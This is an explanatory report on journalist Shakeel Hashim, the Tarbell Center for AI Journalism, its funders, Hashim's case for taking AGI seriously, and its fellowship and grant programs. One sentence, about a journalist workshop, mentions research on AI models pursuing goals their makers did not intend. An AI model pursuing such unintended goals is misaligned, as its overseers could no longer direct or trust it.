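# Shakeel Hashim and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism

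## Who Shakeel Hashim is, what Tarbell is, and who pays for it

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (Tarbell) is a nonprofit that pays for reporting on artificial intelligence. It trains journalists and covers their pay while they work in established newsrooms, makes grants to reporters and news outlets, and publishes Transformer, which covers AI policy. Shakeel Hashim, a business and technology journalist, founded and edits Transformer, and once also held the title of grants director at Tarbell. Tarbell's finances have drawn news coverage because most of its money comes from a single foundation, which thinks advanced AI could pose unprecedented risks and spends heavily on reducing them.

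### Hashim's career

Hashim came to AI from business news. *The Economist hires Hashim as a news editor* (Roush, 2022) lists his earlier jobs as a digital journalist at the newspaper group News UK and an analyst covering business and economics at Finimize, a financial news service. In February 2020 he joined Protocol, a technology news site, where he produced newsletters from London and reported before becoming growth manager, a commercial role. He wrote on Twitter that he had missed "staring at spreadsheets and launching products", and Talking Biz News, a trade site covering business journalists, reported the post. The Economist hired him as a news editor at the start of 2022.

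Hashim then left The Economist, and journalism, to become head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Talking Biz News reported. The centre runs conferences and an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, from evidence and argument, how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Hashim's job was to present the movement to the press. Some of its followers give to global health, others to reducing the suffering of farm animals. Many of its larger donors have come to believe that preventing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction would do more good for the money than either, and they consider AI one of the most likely causes of such a catastrophe.

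Hashim returned to reporting with Tarbell's support. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a fundraising page that Tarbell wrote in 2025 for Manifund, a site where donors back charitable projects, lists him as a journalist in residence for 2024. A residency gives an experienced reporter time and money to cover AI in depth. The other resident that year, Nathaniel Popper, had been a technology correspondent at the New York Times and went on to an editing job at Bloomberg. Hashim stayed at Tarbell. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, Filan's interview with him for the AI safety podcast AXRP, he says he is both grants director and a journalist in residence writing Transformer. AXRP published the interview in January 2025, but the two men discuss Kamala Harris and Donald Trump as rival candidates, so his description dates from before the US election of November 2024.

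A year later the titles had changed. According to the fundraising page on Manifund, the residency had become a permanent position. The page lists Hashim as editor of Transformer and doesn't mention grants. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) gives the same title. Tarbell edited its fundraising page again in September 2026 without changing the entry. Hashim's role in late 2026 is therefore probably editor, and "grants director" probably describes an earlier period, when the program was new and awards were small.

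Cillian Crosson, not Hashim, runs the organisation. He founded it, is its executive director, and answers journalists' questions about its money. He named it after Ida Tarbell, an American reporter of the early twentieth century whose investigation of Standard Oil helped break up the company's monopoly.

The division between Transformer and Tarbell matters when Hashim publishes an opinion. Transformer says its articles represent their writers' views, not those of Tarbell or its fellows and grantees. But Tarbell publishes Transformer, and the foundation that supplies most of Tarbell's income is also Transformer's main funder.

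### From a fellowship to a center

Tarbell began in 2022 as a fellowship for people starting out in journalism. Crosson set it up after going through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities. Training for Good, an organisation he had already co-founded, first housed the fellowship. In September 2023, the foundation then called Open Philanthropy was still funding the fellowship through Training for Good. About a year later, Hashim described Tarbell to Filan as a nonprofit with a fellowship, residencies and a newly launched grants program.

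The early fellowship looked for recruits among effective altruists. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, a notice on the movement's online forum, presented journalism as a neglected career for people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It argued that journalists could hold AI companies to account and "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards". Applicants needed a deep understanding of AI, while newsroom experience was desirable but not essential. The Tarbell Center's current *Fellowship* page makes a more conventional pitch to "journalists and subject-matter experts interested in covering artificial intelligence". The fellowship has a senior track for candidates with at least seven years of professional experience.

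Tarbell's leaders come from both journalism and AI safety. Leah Harrison, whom Tarbell listed as partnerships director in 2025, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg as a reporter, newsroom trainer and managing editor. Sawyer Bernath, the operations director, previously ran the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics. He also sits on the board of FAR AI, the safety research group that hosted the workshop where Filan interviewed Hashim. In that interview, Filan assumed that Tarbell belonged to "the EA artificial intelligence space" (EA stands for effective altruism) and asked why its name did not sound like the others. Hashim answered the question about the name and did not dispute the classification.

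Tarbell's staff was still small for an organisation with eight-figure funding, at 12 people in October 2026. It is preparing to hire more people. It advertised for a head of people and recruitment, whose duties would include designing work tests and helping managers to hire. The advertisement appeared in *Company Profile*, on the careers site of NYWICI, a New York association for women in communications.

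Tarbell's ambitions have grown faster than its payroll. It once hoped to support 1,000 stories by 2029, but on its 2025 fundraising page it raised the target to 10,000 by 2030. On the same page it asked for an additional $6.4 million for its 2026 plans. It wanted to go from 16 fellows a year to 20, double its annual grants for individual reporting projects from $400,000 to $800,000, and set aside $500,000 for a pilot to fund whole newsrooms and new outlets. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the donors who responded, said in a comment on Manifund that he worried Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective so far, though he admitted he had done few calculations.

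In October 2026, Tarbell announced a fund far larger than the pilot, with at least $10 million to be spent by the end of 2027. The money is for institutional grants, Tarbell's term for awards to newsrooms, teams, series and new media ventures. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the first two recipients as a new show called "Machine Gods" ($480,000) and a reporting team at the American public broadcaster NPR ($250,000). Those two awards total $730,000, nearly 50% more than Tarbell had tentatively budgeted for the whole pilot.

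Tarbell's new $10 million fund is much larger than its past giving, but how much larger is unclear. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, puts Tarbell's earlier commitments at about $400,000 over four years, largely for early-career journalists and individual projects. That figure cannot include the fellowship, which had placed 25 people in newsrooms by September 2025 at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars each. According to Tarbell's own documents, the grants program gave out roughly $400,000 in a single year, not four. The increase is therefore perhaps not quite twenty-five-fold, as Abu-Fadel's figure would imply.

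### The donors

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Nearly all of its money comes from the couple, according to InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups and their funders. It also funds work well outside AI, and Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* lists one grant for air quality work and another for housing advocacy. The foundation's communications director told Semafor that AI has enormous potential for science and economic growth but could also pose "some unprecedented risks" (Tani, 2025). *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, the article that reported this statement, also mentions the name change alongside the foundation's irritation at critical press coverage. According to InfluenceWatch, the foundation changed its name to distinguish itself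 from an older grantmaking coalition that shared its old name.

In its first known grant to the fellowship, Open Philanthropy recommended $575,000 to Training for Good, partly for the fellowship and partly for that organisation's general costs. A later version of the grant notice, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, raises the amount to $999,000 as of February 2025. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction" rather than journalism. It followed with $816,000 in November 2024 and $2,888,000 in August 2025.

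The fullest account of Tarbell's total income is Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry in Trace, a database that compiles AI safety grants from public sources. The entry records $25,993,457 from 11 funders between 2022 and autumn 2026.

| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, to Training for Good | September 2023 | $575,000, later raised to $999,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2024 | $816,000 |
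| Open Philanthropy | August 2025 | $2,888,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, all five grants in Trace, under either name | to autumn 2026 | $23,100,930 (89%) |
| Jaan Tallinn, three grants | 2024 to September 2026 | $2,110,000 (8%) |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 2023 | $593,334 (2%) |
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | $150,000 (1%) |
| Private individuals | to 2026 | $39,193, of which Tarbell returned $28,650 |

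Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's survival. His latest grant, $807,000 in September 2026, was for general support. In 2025, the fund also offered to match up to $200,000 of other people's donations. The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for projects that strengthen effective altruism. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its $150,000 gift is well under 1% of the total, but it has caused Tarbell more trouble than any other.

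Six people gave Tarbell a total of $28,650 through Manifund. One was Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and got to know Tarbell's reporters when they interviewed him for articles. In September 2026 Tarbell returned all the money and said it would accept no more through the site, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, a former cryptocurrency executive who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the exchange FTX. Trace still counts the returned gifts, and without them its list of 11 funders would have only five.

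The database also leaves out some donors. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names several that Trace lacks, including the Casey & Family Foundation, the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, ACX Grants and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but gives no amounts. Tarbell's policy is to name everyone who contributes more than $10,000, though the amounts aren't always public. The true total is therefore probably somewhat above $26 million, and Coefficient Giving's share a little under 89%. Another $1 million from other sources would lower that share only to about 86%.

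Most of Coefficient Giving's support appears to be recent. Of its $23.1 million, about $18.4 million falls outside the three itemised grants, or $19.4 million if Trace credits the 2023 grant to Training for Good instead. The remaining grants most likely came after September 2025, because Tarbell was still appealing for $6.4 million then and would hardly have needed to if it had already received them.

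The recent grants are probably meant for the new $10 million fund. Roush's report of the announcement does not identify a donor for the fund, and Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describes Tarbell only as "close to the AI safety movement". But the donors in Trace other than Coefficient Giving have given less than $2.9 million in total since 2022, and Tarbell has already spent some of that. Unless a large donor is missing from the database, at least $7 million of the $10 million has to come from Coefficient Giving. Even then, more than $8 million of the recent grants would be left for the fellowship, Transformer and the center's running costs.

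## Hashim's argument that news outlets under-cover AI

Hashim wants journalists to report seriously on artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone knows when, or whether, it will arrive. He uses the term to mean AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He made his case most fully in *The media reckons with AGI*, a December 2024 essay for the annual predictions series of Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the future of journalism. He had made parts of the same argument shortly before, in his interview with Filan.

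### From developers' beliefs to newsrooms' duties

Hashim writes that people at AI companies are sincerely trying to build computers that can do everything humans can, and that many of them expect to succeed within two years. He cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Senate that AGI was "an entirely serious goal". Because a sincere forecast can still be wrong, he also cites two independent researchers who agree, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. He adds Meta's Yann LeCun, a long-time sceptic who had come to expect AGI within a decade or two, though that forecast is weak support for the claim that AGI is imminent.

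Hashim concedes that the forecasters could be wrong, as earlier ones were. He asks only that people "seriously consider the possibility" that the forecasts are right, because AI was progressing quickly and already beat humans at some PhD-level tasks. *The media needs to start taking AGI seriously*, the shortened version he ran on his own site, Transformer, leaves out the concession and reads as more confident than the original.

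If the forecasters are right, AI could automate large areas of office work. Thousands of human-level systems working in parallel could speed up science, and war, economic growth and democracy could all change. Hashim mentions catastrophic risks last. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024*, an earlier recruiting notice from Tarbell, put them first and said that loss of control over AI, its use as a weapon and mass misinformation received far less attention than they deserved. Hashim's order probably suits editors better, because those who find talk of extinction silly can still see a story in the automation of office work.

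Hashim concludes with an argument about democracy. He says almost everyone who engages seriously with imminent AGI works at an AI company, and that without regulation those companies can decide alone on matters that affect everybody. He exaggerates, since Bengio, Hinton and the safety nonprofits around Tarbell also engage with it seriously, but the public can hardly take part in decisions it hasn't heard about.

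Hashim therefore asks newsrooms to stop dismissing AGI talk as a marketing stunt, quoting Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that doing so "may do readers a disservice". He also asks them to expand AI coverage significantly, with Tarbell's fellowships and grants helping with the cost. He wants reporters to examine what a world with AGI could or should look like, including how police and armies would use it, how it would affect inequality and whether governments are doing enough about the worst risks.

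In early 2025, a new Tarbell employee, writing in a personal capacity, posted *The Case for Journalism on AI* on the effective altruism forum. The post gives several examples of what such reporting can achieve. Vox exposed OpenAI's restrictive non-disclosure agreements, and the company promptly changed them. A cloud provider cut ties with an AI platform after 404 Media reported on the sexual images it was generating. An essay in the Financial Times about a "race to god-like AI" reportedly helped create the political will for a British government taskforce. Only the last example was about AGI, so the case for hiring more AI reporters doesn't depend on AGI being near, although the case for asking them to prepare readers for it does.

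### Numbers, depth and framing

Hashim believes the press under-covers AI in three ways: too few reporters work on it, their stories are too shallow, and they start from the wrong assumptions. He has a different explanation for each.

Hashim blames the shortage of AI reporters mainly on money. He told Filan that "there is a lot" of AI coverage, more than he would have expected a couple of years earlier, and named the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal as papers with dedicated staff. But he still thought there was too little for such a big subject, and saw no spare money in the industry to pay for more. The money has not come back since. *Profit or Nonprofit?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that newspapers lost 77% of their jobs between 2004 and 2019, and that the Washington Post announced in February 2026 that it was laying off nearly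 half its staff.

*The Case for Journalism on AI* reports Hashim's estimate that about 20 journalists worldwide cover AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time, excluding Tarbell's fellows. The post gives no method, list of outlets or definition of full-time, so the estimate rests on Hashim's knowledge of the field. It is probably too low. He had told Filan that lots of national news desks had AI reporters, and that The Information, a technology trade publication, did a lot of AI reporting. Ten outlets with two full-time reporters each would account for all 20. No better headcount seems to have appeared since.

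The lack of depth has more to do with how quickly newsrooms can expand their coverage. Hashim told Filan that AI desks take time to build, and that reporters on existing desks want to cover far more than they can. *The Case for Journalism on AI* adds that outlets that depend on clicks for revenue have little reason to pay for time-consuming reporting, and that busy journalists struggle to find time to learn a technical subject. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a similar point in 2024, in remarks quoted in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. He said that shallow or sensational technology stories cost less and often attract more readers, so the best work tends to appear in specialist publications.

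The best concrete case is OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of its o3 model, which made large gains on very hard technical tests. Most big news sites didn't mention the announcement, according to *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever*, a post that cites Hashim's essay, and the next day's headlines in four major outlets suggested that AI progress was slowing. TIME ran an article making the same complaint about news coverage. But this is only one episode, and OpenAI made the announcement five days before Christmas, when newsrooms are thinly staffed.

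Hashim is most forgiving of how journalists frame AI. He told Filan that most journalists doubt AGI is possible at all, and called this "a very justified skepticism" because technologists have so often promised to change the world and failed. He wants journalists to treat AGI as a hypothetical, even if they don't believe the forecasts, and consider what would happen to the economy, politics and the climate if it came in two years. Filan remarked that magazines publish sympathetic profiles of people who fear AI, but no columnist asks which presidential candidate would handle AGI better. Hashim answered that journalists treat such beliefs as "kooky interesting ideas". Such a column appeared a few days after the recording, according to a note in the transcript.

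Grants that give reporters more time on a story don't convince editors that AGI is plausible. Hashim told Filan he was interested in narrowing the gap between what experts think and what journalists know, and that Tarbell had taken some inspiration from groups that do this for climate reporters. He has since helped with one such effort, a workshop for journalists that FAR AI describes in *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* There he interviewed Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had worked on AI policy in the White House under different administrations.

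### The comparison with climate change

Hashim opens his essay with NASA scientist James Hansen's 1988 Senate testimony that man-made climate change was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. In Hashim's account, journalists then spent decades giving both sides equal standing despite a scientific consensus, which led the public and policymakers to take the problem less seriously. He fears the press may be making the same mistake with AGI.

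The analogy works badly as a lesson about false balance, because reporters who quoted doubters about AGI in 2024 were describing a real dispute, whereas those who set climate sceptics against climate scientists misrepresented a field that largely agreed. Hansen also worked for a government agency, while many of the people forecasting AGI were raising money to build it.

Hashim can reply that his argument doesn't depend on a consensus. Transformer claims only a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, meaning tools powerful enough to reshape it radically. When Hashim relaunched the site in September 2025, he wrote there that "we do not claim to know how likely any of this is", but that the chances in the coming decades were substantial enough to take seriously. This resembles the reasoning for buying insurance. An editor who thinks AGI has a one-in-ten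 chance of arriving within a decade, and would upend most office work if it did, has good reason to assign a reporter to the story now.

Hashim's argument holds, but it doesn't settle how much coverage is enough. He asks for attention "commensurate" with what may be the most consequential story of our time. If there is a one in ten chance that AI is that story, commensurate coverage might be much less than the phrase suggests.

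The comparison works better as a point about timing, since reporters who wait for visible effects start their coverage after the important decisions have been made. Others have since taken the comparison further. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* accuses the political left of refusing to engage with AI, and the historian Rutger Bregman, as summarised in Ground News' *AI denial is now a problem of the Left*, likens the left's attitude to climate denial. The word "denial" implies a settled fact, which Hashim is careful not to claim.

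### Objections

The technology critic Max Read disputes that the press is complacent. "I don't think journalists have been underestimating AI," he says in CJR's *Q&A* (2025), and he calls the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest American papers "unquestionably non-skeptics". Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of the New York Times are good examples. By April 2025, both had told their audiences that AGI was close or that people were underestimating it. But Hashim's complaint was about their colleagues, most of whom may not believe in AGI even if a few star columnists do.

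Read's objection to the term "AGI" is harder to answer. He argues that AGI has no agreed, measurable definition and that talk of its arrival helps companies raise money. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft even let OpenAI end the partnership once its board declared that AGI had been achieved. Hashim's point about sincerity doesn't answer this objection, because sincere forecasts attract investors as well as cynical ones do. Transformer's preferred term, "transformative AI", at least avoids implying a single threshold, though it is no easier to measure. Hashim has also criticised the forecasters, writing in *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* that the head of Anthropic predicts extreme danger but proposes timid policies, which makes it "all too easy to dismiss his warnings as hype and bluster".

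Readers of *The Case for Journalism on AI*, which listed the "marketing hype" framing among the failings of AI coverage, defended sceptical reporting on other grounds. One commenter replied that doubting rapid progress is perfectly valid, that some AI leaders' actions don't match their words, and that it would be "a huge mistake" to make support for journalism depend on such views. The post's author largely conceded, agreeing that the hype claim was "not baseless". Another commenter offered a better standard, saying that an article calling AI "fancy autocomplete" could be excellent if it argued the case. This commenter objected to writers who rewrite press releases or express distaste for Silicon Valley instead of giving reasons. Hashim's demand should probably be narrowed in the same way, so that journalists may conclude that AGI talk is marketing if they have examined the arguments.

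Freethink makes the opposite complaint, that reporters were too ready to repeat warnings of doom. It cites an analysis of British coverage in early 2023 in which only 13% of headlines concerned positive uses of AI. Reporters rarely explained that many of the warnings came from effective altruism and from rationalism, an overlapping movement devoted to better reasoning, and they rarely named funders such as Moskovitz and Tallinn. Freethink wants journalists to ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work. Hashim's essay answers the last question poorly, since it names his employer but not his employer's donors. Still, alarming headlines don't refute his argument, because a journalist can write about killer robots without working through what AGI would do.

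Another worry is that speculation about the future draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Across three experiments, 10,800 people saw headlines about catastrophic risk, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which worried people more. This suggests readers can worry about both, but an editor with one AI reporter still has to choose what that reporter covers.

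Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that reporting is scarce. In a November 2025 review of Tarbell that Manifund reproduces, he wrote that there was "certainly a lot more tech reporting and more every day" and that he never had trouble finding material. He wasn't sure the field needed more investment, though he thought journalism needed to be better and would have been happy to see Tarbell get more money. His doubt weakens the claim about numbers but has little bearing on the one about depth. He is also an unusually dedicated reader, so he may find far more coverage than someone who skims one newspaper.

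### Coverage since the essay

There is no good data on how many journalists cover AI or how well they do it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the study of AI discourse at scale as still "relatively small". The most useful figures come from a finance paper, Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), which searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those containing both an AI term and a word for risk or uncertainty. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, increasing especially sharply after 2022. If the Journal published as much in 2025 as in an average year, that is about eight articles a day.

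The filter is broad, because an article can mention a chatbot in one paragraph and recession fears in another. Shen used software to sort the articles into 18 themes, and dropped four because at most three of the 20 most typical articles in each discussed harm from AI. None of the remaining themes matched the category for AI system safety and failures. This is at most weak support for Hashim's argument, because the matching was loose. For example, the category labelled "misinformation" peaked with news about AI laws and executive orders. The sample also included at least one article about human extinction.

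Wider studies show which kinds of AI risk get covered. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sampled news from 27 countries and found that existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sampled 12,385 articles about AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries. Neither sample can show whether the articles were good.

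On this evidence, Hashim's complaint about the quantity of coverage has held up least well. His complaint about framing has also weakened, at least at leading outlets. In November 2026 Fortune published a magazine article by Kahn headlined "Welcome to the singularity". Dismissive articles still appear elsewhere. In May 2026 an article from the University of Technology Sydney compared press coverage of a forecast by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, to shark-attack stories. Suleyman had predicted that white-collar jobs had 12 to 18 months left, and business and technology outlets were still repeating the prediction three months later.

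That recycling fits a different criticism, made by the researcher Felix Simon in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, that journalists tend to take AI developers' claims at face value. If he is right, reporters now need less persuading that AI matters and more time to check what companies tell them. That would make Hashim's complaint about depth the strongest part of his argument.

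AI progress has strengthened his premise since he wrote the essay. The best model available then had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person up to 41 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration*. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two-year forecasts he cited end this month, and whether they came true depends on the definition of AGI, as Read warned. Faster progress also gives reporters more to cover. In an April 2026 advertisement for a head of audience, Hashim wrote that AI policy was moving faster than any newsroom could keep up with. A job advertisement is weak evidence, but a newspaper could easily have doubled its AI desk since 2024 and still have fallen further behind.

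## How the fellowship, grants and residencies turn money into reporting

Tarbell mostly pays for reporters' time. The fellowship funds a year of it, a reporting grant funds a single project, and an institutional grant can fund a whole team. This approach makes sense if Hashim is right that coverage lacks depth because busy journalists can't learn a technical subject between deadlines.

### The fellowship

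Applications for the 2027-28 fellowship closed on November 22, 2026. The Tarbell Center gives applicants a work test in December and January, then interviews candidates in January and February. Newsrooms hold their own interviews in February and March, and selection ends in late March.

In the previous round, applicants sent a CV, some short answers and one to three writing samples, then spent two or three hours on a task that tested how well they would do in a newsroom covering AI. A one-hour interview with Tarbell and one to three interviews with possible host newsrooms followed, according to Opportunities for Africans, a site that advertises scholarships and fellowships.

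Tarbell therefore screens applicants before newsrooms meet them. A newsroom can presumably turn a candidate down, but it can't choose someone Tarbell has rejected. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Understanding of AI and ideological alignment are harder to separate than the statement implies, because an assessor who finds the risks of AI obvious may mistake an applicant's doubt about them for ignorance.

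Fellows train before they do any reporting. From June 7 to August 6, 2027, they will take a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and then meet in person for a week of talks and workshops. Tarbell has also taught journalists who aren't fellows. *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* describes its one-day workshop in Washington, where Helen Toner explained why experts disagree about when AGI will come, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI presented work on how models come to pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

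From September to May, fellows work as reporters in a host newsroom, and some stay for another year. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME, MIT Technology Review and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit. In 2024 the hosts were more specialised, and Tarbell named only five, including The Information, the European policy site Euractiv and the legal site Lawfare. Its partners now include USA Today, CNBC and the Seattle Times, whose readers are much less likely to follow AI already. All the partners are in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong, and Tarbell rarely sponsors visas, so most people without the right to work in one of those places have little chance of a fellowship.

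Pay has risen quickly. Tarbell advertised a stipend of up to $50,000 for the class of 2025. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* that the next round offered considerably more. The current round has raised pay again.

| Class starting | Advertised pay | Advertised pay, senior fellows | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | up to $50,000 | – | 7 |
| 2025 | up to $50,000 | – | 16 |
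| 2026 | $60,000 to $80,000 | $90,000 to $110,000 | 20 planned |
| 2027 | $75,000 to $120,000 | $115,000 to $135,000 | not yet chosen |

The old stipend of $50,000 covered a nine-month placement, equivalent to about $67,000 a year. The top rate for an ordinary fellow is now 1.8 times the old rate if the new salaries are annual, or 2.4 times if they also cover nine months. It is unclear whether Tarbell reached its target of 20 fellows in 2026, but salaries for 20 ordinary fellows at current rates would cost between $1.5 million and $2.4 million.

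Senior fellows now need seven years of professional experience, up from five in the previous round. Unlike a beginner, who might never have found a reporting job without Tarbell, someone with that much experience probably could have, though perhaps not one that allowed nine months on AI.

### Reporting grants and residencies

A reporting grant supports one project by a freelancer or staff reporter anywhere in the world. The 2026 awards range from $1,000 to $20,000, and the maximum the year before was $15,000. They can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's own time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). Being paid for their time matters a lot to freelancers, who often get a flat fee however long a story takes.

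The summer 2026 round had six priorities:

- accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models
- AI policy and politics
- explainers and analysis
- AI in governments and militaries
- effects on labour
- AI developments in China

Tarbell wants the stories to appear in established outlets and mainly funds written work, according to a notice on the events page of CASW, an American science writers' organisation.

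A panel of judges scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, according to The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a very hostile newsletter article that draws on Tarbell's own website. The article also reports that Tarbell's grants have cost an average of more than $7,600 per published story, which it presents as extravagant. That is about a month's pay for a fellow on $90,000 a year. This would be a lot for a routine news article, but an investigation can easily take a reporter more than a month. At $7,600 per story, an annual budget of $400,000 pays for about 53 stories.

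Residencies are for senior journalists who want to learn a subject before they write about it. Hashim's examples to Filan were a China specialist and a crypto reporter moving to AI. The Tarbell Center (2025) listed three residents to date in its fundraising appeal. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at the technology site Rest of World, was covering AI in China. Nathaniel Popper spent six months researching AI and exploring ideas for journalism projects before he went to Bloomberg. Hashim's residency grew into Transformer.

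Tarbell hoped to support eight residents a year by 2027, each for six to twelve months. Three residents are too few to judge the program by, especially since one later worked for Tarbell. The benefits are also hard to trace. If Popper now edits AI stories better because of his six months of reading, those stories won't appear on any list of Tarbell-supported articles.

### Institutional grants

A reporting grant ends when the story is finished, and the reporter may then go back to covering something else. The institutional grants Tarbell announced in October 2026 can pay for reporting teams, investigative units and new publications, which might cover AI for years. Crosson said the grants would also let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives, according to Abu-Fadel.

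Tarbell plans to divide the $10 million mostly into grants of $50,000 to $500,000. The fund could pay for 20 grants at the top of that range or 200 at the bottom. The number may be lower, because Tarbell is also willing to make multimillion-dollar grants to selected projects, and two or three of those would use much of the money.

The first two awards, to the show "Machine Gods" and to NPR's Power and Influence team, used 7.3% of the fund. The $480,000 for "Machine Gods" is close to the usual maximum. Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who previously hosted the podcast "Hard Fork", make and host the show in partnership with NPR. Roush reported that it is primarily a video program, free to watch and released twice a week. If the grant covers one year, it comes to about $4,600 an episode.

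The $250,000 for the Power and Influence team will help NPR expand its coverage of how AI affects politics, money and power, according to Tani. It is about enough to pay two of Tarbell's senior fellows for a year.

The NPR grant seems to address Hashim's complaint about depth better than the grant to Newton and Roose. Both were already among America's best-known technology journalists, and long before the grant Roose had been telling his audience that AGI was close. They will probably reach more people than an investigative desk, but they needed less help to get started on AI. Fewer people would notice if the same $480,000 went to a local paper with no AI reporter, but the paper would gain more from it.

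Tarbell announced both grants as it opened applications, so it apparently chose the recipients outside the open competition. Other newsrooms have until December 11, 2026 to apply. The priorities overlap with those for reporting grants but add lobbying and campaign finance, incidents involving AI, and AI's "transformative potential". The last priority resembles what Hashim asked editors to take seriously in 2024.

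### Transformer

Transformer is the only program in which Tarbell itself publishes the journalism. Hashim launched it in 2024 as a weekly newsletter and wrote most of it alone. He relaunched it in September 2025 with three new colleagues: Jasper Jackson, who came from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, as managing editor; Celia Ford, a neuroscientist who had worked at Vox and Wired, as a reporter in the San Francisco Bay Area; and Jamie Condliffe, formerly of the New York Times, as opinion editor.

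The publication is for "decision-makers", by which Tarbell mainly means people in government and industry. Readers still get the weekly briefing and one or two other stories by email, and the website carries more. The first features after the relaunch covered California's AI safety bill SB 53, a proposal to make AI chips report their location so that smugglers can't move them unnoticed, and the often misguided debate over AI's environmental impact. Most general newspapers would struggle to find room for the story about chips.

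Tarbell still appears to publish Transformer. In May 2026 Transformer described Tarbell as its publisher and parent organisation, and in July the Civic Tech Field Guide listed it as a Tarbell project.

Transformer had just over 6,000 subscribers at the relaunch, and Tarbell wanted more than 40,000 in 2026. Subscriber numbers might be the wrong measure, since a few hundred well-placed officials would matter more to Hashim's purpose than tens of thousands of enthusiasts. Tarbell says that the New York Times, Politico and the Financial Times have cited Transformer, which is better evidence that influential people read it. But one of the warmest endorsements on the Manifund page comes from Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who calls it "a critical epistemic infrastructure for the community", presumably meaning the AI safety community, which didn't need persuading.

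### What the reporting has achieved

Tarbell mostly reports its success by counting what it has supported, which by September 2025 was more than 50 journalists and at least 25 grant projects. At $7,600 each, the 10,000 stories it hopes to support by 2030 would cost $76 million, almost three times the total funding Tarbell is known to have received. Most of the stories will have to come from fellows, who can write many on one salary, and from the newsrooms it funds. A target like this encourages quick stories over the slower ones that Hashim thinks the press lacks.

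On its fundraising page at Every.org, a donation site, Tarbell also lists 12 stories it is proud of. They include an investigation of the arms company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, a report on AI's energy use and an article about gambling bots. Only one, on engineered pandemics, is plainly about a catastrophe, though several others deal with how to test AI for safety. The list shows that Tarbell pays for a variety of work, but Tarbell chose the examples, so they may not be typical. The list also doesn't cover what happened after the stories were published.

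The best evidence of how this money becomes reporting is the work of Effie Webb, a fellow at The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In October 2025 she reported on Character.AI, a site where users create and talk to chatbots with invented personalities. One bot imitated the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and quickly drew her into a role-play in which she was being exploited on his island. Others posed as doctors or asked for personal information. A week later the company announced a ban on under-18s. *Children and chatbots* (2025), an edition of the Bureau's newsletter The Spark, called the ban "a remarkable result".

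Webb's story was probably a small part of why Character.AI banned teenagers from talking to its chatbots. The company acted after many lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Fortune (2025) and the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* both mentioned the Epstein bot, but alongside older scandals, including bots that impersonated dead British teenagers. The Bureau itself has since linked the age limits to the lawsuits.

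The ban also led some of the users it shut out to look for sites with fewer restrictions, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found. Dozens of small chatbot platforms have appeared since the larger companies came under pressure. The developer of one admitted to the Bureau that people sent the site sensitive data, which still needed to be encrypted.

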